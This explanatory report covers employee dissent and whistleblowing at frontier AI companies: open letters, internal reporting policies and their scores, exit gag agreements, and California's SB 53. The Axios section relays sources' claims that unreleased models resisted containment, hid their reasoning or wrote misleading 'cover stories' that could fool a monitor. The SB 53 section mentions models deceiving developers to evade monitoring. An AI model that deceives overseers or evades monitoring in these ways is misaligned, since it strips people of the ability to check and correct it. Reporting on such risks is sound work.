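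Some signatories disagreed with their employers, but the shared text does not show this. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed, wrote in the thread archived by The Code that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". As Stan points out, the statement does not call on anyone to pause or slow down now, only to make it possible later. ABC7 Los Angeles nevertheless reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The wording suited both people who wanted to slow down immediately and executives who wanted the option of doing so later.

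The statement's largest omission is that it requires nothing of the companies themselves. It doesn't commit them to slowing down, sharing test results or letting inspectors in, and it doesn't say what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who would decide. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, raised part of this gap in a comment beside his signature, saying he would also like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

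A statement with firm commitments would probably have attracted fewer executives. Schulman also thought the weaker version was useful because it helped establish common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and know that others know they know it. A researcher who worries about the pace of work may say nothing for fear of being the only one. Raising the subject in a meeting is much easier after more than a thousand colleagues, including the boss, have signed.

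### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks

On the night Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger and Marks supported him under their own names while staying at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%.

Marks's thread, which he labelled as personal, was longer and in places harsher. He wrote that developers carry on despite the danger partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. In his view, existing methods can nudge models towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. He wrote that "insofar as there is a plan", it is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people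 can align today's models.

The posts contain several kinds of claim, and some can be checked, although Axios called warnings like these "impossible to validate or appraise". The posts are good evidence of what Hubinger and Marks believe. Nolan reports that Pachocki had just set out a similar idea at OpenAI, a rival company, which gives some support to Marks's description of the plan. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no figures, but an anonymous staff survey could settle whether this is true. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can test in advance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher outside the companies, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

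The posts were mild dissent. Neither man opposed a particular decision, and Hubinger thought the company was trying its best. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) quotes another post, from September, in which Hubinger warned that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting an essay by Amodei, so he was hardly defying his chief executive. In late November, Mills was still describing Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead.

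Others spoke up around the same time. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, quotes Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI. Hours before Coxon's thread, Clark wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving.

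Some staff told CNN that they were speaking up now because they expected to lose influence once AI systems could do much of their work. Threatening to leave gives researchers little leverage if they are easy to replace. This explains their urgency without assuming bad faith, but it also gives researchers a personal interest in slowing the automation of research, apart from the danger to everyone else.

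### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published Mills's account of a broader argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with it. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and employed many people who no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. If that reasoning is false, the monitor may approve something it should have stopped.

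People inside and outside the companies were debating three options. The first was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. The second was to keep the models in-house but give outsiders some access through products for business, science or mathematics. The third and most drastic was to stop training new models. Some of the insiders thought the control problem could be fixed.

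Keeping a model in-house would make it harder for criminals to misuse but would do little to stop it from misbehaving on its own. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the worst incidents so far, including the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point in reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and mentioned a delay to pretraining. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The public would also know less about a model used only internally, because SB 53 requires a published report only on release.

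Two dozen sources is a lot for an anonymous story, and it makes invention by one disgruntled person very unlikely. The number is weaker evidence if many of them were repeating the same few conversations. Readers can't tell how many work at each company, how many had seen the test results themselves, or how many favoured each course. "Many employees" is the sources' impression, not a count. Their motives may also have differed. A safety researcher who lost an argument at work might hope that publicity would reopen it, while somebody with shares might welcome reports that the company's secret models are extremely powerful.

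Some of the report's claims are better supported. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, so the existence of much stronger internal models is not in doubt. In their quoted replies, neither company denied that staff were worried. The claims about uncontrollable models and false reasoning are much harder to assess without the companies' test records.

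Several employees also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry most. Both could be right if executives fear superintelligence in general but don't follow the alarming details of this month's tests. The anonymous employees may also have taken a decision they disliked as proof that the person who made it wasn't worried.

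### Staff who think the caution excessive

Some employees have the opposite complaint, that their company moves too slowly or exaggerates its warnings. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google that later became LaMDA, and they pressed the company to release it to the public. Executives refused, partly on safety grounds. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters.

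Their case shows how hard it is to say who was right in such a dispute. ChatGPT's success a year later made clear that the public badly wanted chatbots and that Google had given up a large commercial lead. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both men back. But its executives had been worried about something real. Families sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children, including some who died by suicide.

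Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thought the warnings were wrong, and in 2024 he called fears that AI would threaten humanity "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and a real ability to reason and plan, so they were nowhere near dangerous. The Riemann proof makes it much harder to argue that these systems can't reason. It doesn't settle whether they would ever harm people on their own initiative, since a model could excel at mathematics and still follow instructions.

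The public probably hears less from employees who see little danger than their numbers warrant. An engineer who thinks a launch is perfectly safe has no reason to call a reporter, and usually gets what they want when the product ships. Hiring may also make such employees scarcer. The Brookings article says some AI laboratories want to hire only "true believers". People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to join, and perhaps also more likely to think it could end the world. A researcher who had left one company told CNN that people often discussed the danger at Silicon Valley parties, so employees who fear it are not reaching their views independently.

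### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Most of the public evidence about staff dissent over catastrophic risk comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, the best-documented recent disputes concern military work. Research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over current military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

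In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner describes months of argument inside the company against an AI deal with the Pentagon. He raised his objections with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, messaged the chief executive, and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give way, and then the company quietly signed. Outsiders have this detailed account of a failed internal objection only because Turner left and wrote it. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, complicated their company's attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon. Researchers are probably a smaller part of Google's business than of Anthropic's, which may explain some of the difference.

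DeepMind's British staff have since sought union recognition, which nobody seems to have tried at the American companies. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a recognition ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify. A union official said that management had ignored the staff and minimised their problems. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to staff on both sides of the union question and had acted in good faith. A ballot would give outsiders an anonymous, independently supervised count of staff opinion, which they lack for the other companies, but it would measure support for a union rather than belief that AI is dangerous.

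Less is known about Meta. Zhao and Summer Yue, the company's director of alignment and risk, signed the July statement, which suggests that some senior people there share the worry.

There is even less dissent of this kind at xAI, and none of the first twenty names shown on the statement's page belongs to its staff. In February 2025 the xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker resigned after the company, by his account, told him to delete a post or be fired. The post was his personal ranking of AI models for coding, with xAI's forthcoming model below some of OpenAI's. A year later The Verge quoted an unnamed former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. One anonymous remark can't establish that, but the threat De Kraker described would probably discourage other xAI staff from criticising the company's safety work in public.

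## Internal channels for raising a concern

Employees who don't want to criticise their company in public can use its formal internal channel for whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The company's policy sets out how the channel works, and employees would want to check several of its terms before making a report.

The policy has to specify who it covers, since contractors, former employees and outside testers may know as much about a model as staff do. It also has to define which concerns it covers. A policy limited to lawbreaking would exclude concerns about a model that is dangerous but legal, and one limited to breaches of company rules would exclude the complaint that the rules are too weak.

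A report can fail because it reaches the wrong person. A manager may have made the decision being reported, and a company lawyer has to protect the company, not the person reporting. The investigator needs enough technical knowledge to understand the complaint and enough distance from the people involved to judge it fairly.

Anonymity protects people who fear the consequences of reporting, but investigators often need to ask them questions. A good system therefore lets both sides exchange messages without revealing the reporter's name. Software can't fully protect the reporter's identity, however, because the details of a report can narrow down who wrote it, as when only five people knew about a test result.

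Companies usually forbid retaliation, meaning punishment for reporting something. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, has found that some of these people expect retaliation less obvious than dismissal. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an insider who anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and pays for useful tips. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had gone to their employer first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. It is believable that reporting internally first makes retaliation more likely, but not safe to conclude that it does so by about six times, as the figures imply at face value. The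 percentages describe different groups of people, and an employer can't punish a confidential tip it never hears about. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to be very cautious about company channels.

A company's policy may let employees appeal to the board of directors when managers reject a report. The company can also publish how many reports it received and what it did about them, which would help employees decide whether using the channel is worth the risk.

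### Anthropic's policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Unpublished internal policies cover other misconduct. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing rules also protect people who raise credible safety concerns even when no policy has been broken, but it has not published the terms of that protection.

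Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks it also covers research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that supplies reporting hotlines. Under the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, who was in charge of carrying out the RSP. Reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This was a weak safeguard because Kaplan and Amodei are both founders of the company.

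The policy forbids retaliation and treats internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, although AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. Anthropic also promised to check its compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI considered this a first among frontier developers.

Anthropic adopted a revised policy internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision adds reporting channels, gives employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and aligns the policy with a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires that staff have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer's conduct, at least one recipient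 must be a board member.

Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any breach it confirms and recording its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In that case, Anthropic may also tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the RSP's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

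The policy has no fixed deadline for answering a report and no formal appeal. A larger weakness is that the same officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, rules on what the RSP means, and receives reports that somebody has broken it.

### OpenAI's policy

In a three-page policy published in October 2024, OpenAI (2024) invited staff to take concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline. The policy set no deadlines and offered feedback case by case. Concerns about company decisions, including "research and product roadmap or launches", went back to the teams responsible for those decisions. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for lacking specific guarantees and for involving the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint turned into a dispute.

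OpenAI (2026) replaced this on 12 January with a 13-page policy that puts the Compliance team in charge of the hotline and reviewing reports. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. Former employees get protection only through an appendix on European Union law.

The new policy divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, breaches of law and "intentional violations" of OpenAI's policies on safe development, testing or use of AI. AI safety concerns are much broader and include any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or society, failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, and gaps in testing or launch procedures.

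OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally sends an update within 30 days. The investigator interviews people, gathers documents and reports the findings to "the appropriate manager", who helps decide the outcome. Serious allegations may go to the board's Audit Committee. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

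Under the policy, Compliance reviews safety concerns, but a review "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises OpenAI's leaders on risks and safeguards) or the Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the employee once the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

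AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived. AIWI praised the new deadlines but did not mention that they appear only in the misconduct procedure. It still found no appeal process, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, and little evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. The policy also omits some requirements of California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who reported the concern, although OpenAI may meet them in practice.

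The ban on retaliation covers dismissal and demotion, as well as subtler treatment such as isolating someone. But retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI, citing sexual discrimination, fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. No one can tell from the order of events alone whether that opposition played any part. AIWI also warns that promises in a company policy may not be enforceable beyond what the law already guarantees, particularly for at-will staff.

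OpenAI employees may report a concern to a government agency without telling the company first. Leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct, however, so an employee who raises a concern that way could be investigated.

### A skipped test

Suppose an engineer discovers that several teams are already using a new model, but can't find the results of a sabotage test that the engineer believes the company's rules required first. That belief needs checking, because developers don't complete all their testing before internal deployment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said in a survey that external safety tests of its leading model had finished only after broad internal deployment.

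At Anthropic, the engineer could make an informal enquiry or file a report through the hotline. Sending the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer would be risky, because the officer may have approved the model's use and could decide that the RSP never required the test. The executive who doesn't report to the officer looks like a better choice, but may well report to Dario Amodei, who makes the final decision with the officer on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the engineer alleges that the officer personally let the model through, a board member must receive the report too.

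The report could then stall in the investigation, which has no deadline. The RSP does not require anyone to stop using the model in the meantime. Unless Anthropic quickly confirms a breach and judges the risk material, the board might not hear about the report until the next quarterly update, up to three months later, and by then the model could have written much of the company's code.

A company may also respond to a confirmed breach by loosening the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days past its three-month limit, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The extension may have been sensible, but an engineer who had reported the delay might have hoped for a different response.

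At OpenAI, the engineer's report would be handled differently depending on why the test didn't happen. If someone knowingly broke a policy, that would be misconduct, and an investigator would have to look into it. If someone forgot the test or sincerely thought it unnecessary, the report would probably count as a safety concern. The engineer is unlikely to know the reason without an investigation.

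If treated as a safety concern, the report would go to Compliance and whichever experts it consulted. Those experts could include people who worked on the model, because few others would understand the test and the policy provides for a conflict-of-interest check only in misconduct cases. Compliance might conclude that the right people had already considered the matter and end the review. If it passed the report to the Safety Advisory Group, that group might already have cleared the model. The Safety and Security Committee would be the most independent audience, but Compliance decides whether the report reaches it.

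The 2024 policy would have handled the same report less predictably. It listed breaches of company policy on safe testing as reportable, even if unintentional, but it also sent complaints about launches back to the teams in charge, so the engineer's report could have gone to the person who skipped the test.

### Scores for the policies

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether a policy protects people who make honest mistakes. It drew the items mainly from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI. It relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave 0 wherever it had no information. It repeated the exercise for the index it published in July 2026.

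| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The averages give equal weight to five groups of items: reporting channels, protection, investigation, oversight of the system, and AI safety, so the four items on AI safety count for as much as the eight on channels. All five companies scored well below their averages on oversight of the system, where the highest score in 2026 was Meta's 2.

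Meta's rise shows how much the scores depend on disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to answer the earlier survey. It answered in 2026 and told the institute that it was developing a way to report breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic risks. Those reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The last two may be close to the decisions in question, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is.

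Small differences between companies' scores mean very little. Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its score rose by 0.7. The 2026 table gives Google 10 on each of the four AI safety items but lists their average as 9. With the correct average of 10, Google would score 5.8 and come first.

Some marks are hard to reconcile with the policies. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although the policy says the Integrity Line allows it. A 10 on this item would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6. OpenAI also received 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could not find such a channel in the same document. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for meeting deadlines, although its deadlines don't apply to safety concerns.

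The scores still help identify gaps that several companies share. In both editions, every company received 0 for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after an investigation and for measuring how well its system works. The evidence for xAI in both editions was its 2025 survey response, which listed no deadlines and no specific forms of retaliation prohibited by its policy.

### Publishing the policies and the results

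AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 with support from more than 30 organisations and experts. The campaign sorts companies into three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and gives contact details. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, with enough detail for outsiders to judge its scope, procedures and protections. Level 2 requires evidence about results, such as the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, and how satisfied whistleblowers were.

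When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published its policy. Anthropic published a partial one in December. Google has a public code of conduct but keeps its more detailed policies private. xAI has published no policy. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its full policy is available to all personnel and summarised in its public code of conduct.

Meta's explanation doesn't help job applicants or regulators. Staff may also hesitate to look at a policy they can access internally, whereas they could read a public one without leaving a trace at work. An insider told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and a former insider said managers automatically learned which employees had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

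Trade secrets justify limiting what employees may disclose more than they justify keeping a whistleblowing policy private. In a statement accompanying its new policy, OpenAI (2026) said it still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to the technology's importance for US national security. Few people would want an employee to publish a model's weights to draw attention to a safety concern. But AIWI replies that a whistleblowing policy contains procedures and legal guarantees, which competitors can't use to build a better model. It notes that companies such as ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, and the brewer Heineken publish theirs.

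OpenAI seems to treat safety concerns separately to keep them manageable, since a company whose staff argue about safety every day could hardly open a formal investigation into each disagreement. It argues that people can disagree about these concerns in good faith, and that resolving them can require a lot of context, so they are often best discussed in ordinary research and launch meetings. Anthropic limits its published procedure to suspected breaches of the RSP and handles other concerns under its internal policies. Even so, OpenAI could promise a dated, written answer to each safety concern and let the employee appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, neither of which would require a full investigation.

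No frontier developer regularly publishes how many reports it received and what followed. AIWI found none at Level 2, and the Future of Life Institute's zeros for measuring effectiveness in July 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic has come closest, by informally sharing some information about use of its channel during a review of its RSP with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When Anthropic disclosed the late evaluations in 2024, it described shortfalls but did not say whether an employee had reported them.

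Such figures would need careful reading, because a low number of reports could mean either that little went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which more reports were associated with fewer government fines and lawsuits. This may be because companies that welcome complaints are better run in other ways too. Publishing whistleblowing statistics is common elsewhere, and 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study did so. Anthropic already prepares quarterly updates on RSP reports for its board, so publishing at least the number of reports would take little extra work.

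## Gag agreements and whistleblower law

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids a person from revealing a company's private information. AI developers use them to protect model weights, training methods and customers' data. A non-disparagement clause protects a company's reputation by forbidding a person from criticising a present or former employer, even if the criticism is true and based only on public information. The attorney Shen (2024) writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that such clauses have long been standard in separation agreements, the contracts people sign when they leave a job.

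Employers have ordinary reasons for wanting gag agreements. A company that answers a former employee's accusations may invite a lawsuit, so it would rather pay for silence. The employee usually gets severance pay in return and can refuse the deal. Courts generally won't enforce gag agreements against someone who reports a crime to the authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to it.

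### OpenAI's exit papers

Employees normally keep their equity (shares in the company) for good once they have earned it, or "vested". OpenAI, however, required departing employees to sign a "general release" to keep theirs. A release is usually a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as reporting that the agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it.

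Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) reviews the documents Vox obtained. OpenAI gave departing staff seven days to sign their exit agreements, although their original contracts allowed 60, and discouraged at least one of them from consulting a lawyer. It gave more time when people pushed back. When some objected to losing their equity, it threatened to exclude them from its tender offers, the share sales it arranged for staff. A lawyer who writes such agreements told Mowshowitz that much of this was standard practice, but objected to the seven-day limit and to turning a release of claims into a lifelong ban on criticism.

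Because the terms were secret, people who signed couldn't warn those who left after them. Mowshowitz believes Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to refuse to sign. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but *OpenAI Exodus* notes that he was still under an NDA, so he couldn't reveal the company's confidential information.

Altman apologised on 18 May and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Four days later Vox published documents that, as Gizmodo reported, he and other senior executives had signed. Altman had signed the incorporation papers that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. He may have forgotten the clause or never read it, but he had the opportunity to know about it. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, yet its chief operating officer signed exit papers with similar language as late as 29 April.

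On 23 May OpenAI withdrew the terms. In a memo described in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. The exception may matter most for senior people, who were best placed to negotiate mutual terms. Mowshowitz doubted that the memo was legally binding and pointed out that it didn't mention tender offers. The following month OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike in tender offers.

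In July, an anonymous complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's wider employment contracts became public. According to Transformer, the contracts appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm KKC, alleged that the contracts were illegal. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar reports to regulators. The complaint also concerned the SEC's rewards for tips. In ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's practices seemed to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and from receiving the compensation they were due.

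Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking, among other things, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A low number would have been hard to interpret, because a clause that frightens employees also discourages them from asking.

### Similar terms at other developers

Anthropic said in mid-2024 that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on 1 June, and it promised not to enforce the old ones against people raising safety concerns. It also said it had never tied them to vested equity, which makes its case much less serious than OpenAI's. But some of the agreements were secret too. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda describes signing a secret non-disparagement clause in return for a cash payment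 after six months at Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic released him when he asked. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered refusing.

The dispute at Google DeepMind broke out in November 2026. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, says that most London staff had agreed when they were hired to a broad ban on disparaging the company. Dozens of them discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee thought the company's main aim was to intimidate staff.

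According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google responded that it doesn't apply the ban to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires. Current staff who joined on the old terms want their contracts changed as well. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, partly credits Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over military contracts, for Google's change of position on former staff.

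Meta has used its contract terms against a critic. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court, to bar her from promoting the book. In late 2025 she appeared on stage in London and mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook. An AI researcher at Meta would have noticed her case, even though it wasn't about catastrophic risk from AI. No comparable agreement has come to light at xAI, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since OpenAI's stayed secret for years.

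### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and four of those still did, all of them anonymous. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to commit to four principles:

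1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity and similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
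4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories rightly argue that companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and dangers that outsiders don't. They add that companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and no duty to share it with the public, which was largely right in June 2024. SB 53 has since imposed duties to share information with both.

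They also claim that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Journalists, courts and outside testers can also do some of this, but they often need an insider to tell them where to look, as Vox did.

The next claim is that confidentiality agreements stop staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. This overstates the law, because such agreements can't lawfully prevent a report to the SEC. It is closer to the truth about how staff behave, since an employee who reads "you may not disclose" and doesn't know about the exceptions will probably keep quiet.

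The signatories' central premise is that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI break no law. This fits federal securities law and the general whistleblower statute in California, where most of them had worked, but not the law everywhere. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has also protected people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers danger to anyone's health or safety, and voids contract terms to the extent that they would prevent a protected report. Google therefore can't lawfully use its London contracts to block such a report, though they might still restrict general criticism.

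A developer that misleads investors about its safety work may break securities law even if the danger itself is legal. Under SB 53, a large developer now also breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework. But neither rule helps someone who thinks the framework is too weak.

The letter's premises are mostly sound, at least for California in 2024, but they support new legislation better than they support its request. The signatories doubt that companies' governance arrangements can restrain them, yet ask those companies for voluntary promises. The fourth principle would also be hard to apply, because an employee and a company will often disagree about whether an internal process has failed or is merely slow.

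### What SB 53 gives employees

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended such protections to the state's governor. The law's main protections cover only a "covered employee", which *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

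SB 53 protects covered employees who report that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its work creates a catastrophic risk, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it. In the second case, the danger to people's health or safety must be "specific and substantial". Employees may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Developers may not punish such a report or enforce a contract that prevents it. But the act doesn't ban non-disparagement clauses in general. A lifelong ban like OpenAI's on public criticism would be compatible with the act if it made exceptions for legally protected reports.

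Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. Someone could therefore use it properly and still lack SB 53's protection against retaliation if their concern turned out to have little basis.

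The law defines "covered employee" narrowly, but it gives those employees substantial protection in court. An employee who sues must show that making a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees because companies rarely admit to retaliation. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

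In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). The burden of proof is important in a case like this. Under SB 53's standard, a covered employee who proved that protected warnings contributed to a dismissal would not also have to disprove every other reason the company gave.

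Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the notices that tell staff their rights, but thinks SB 53 falls short. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined "employee" more broadly and included some contractors. Staff outside SB 53's definition can still report violations of the act under the state's general whistleblower statute, but not a danger that breaks no law. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy lets all its staff use the anonymous channel, which suggests that OpenAI may be reading "covered employee" broadly. Nobody outside the state government yet knows how often employees use the law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about their reports each year, starting in 2027.

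### Protection elsewhere

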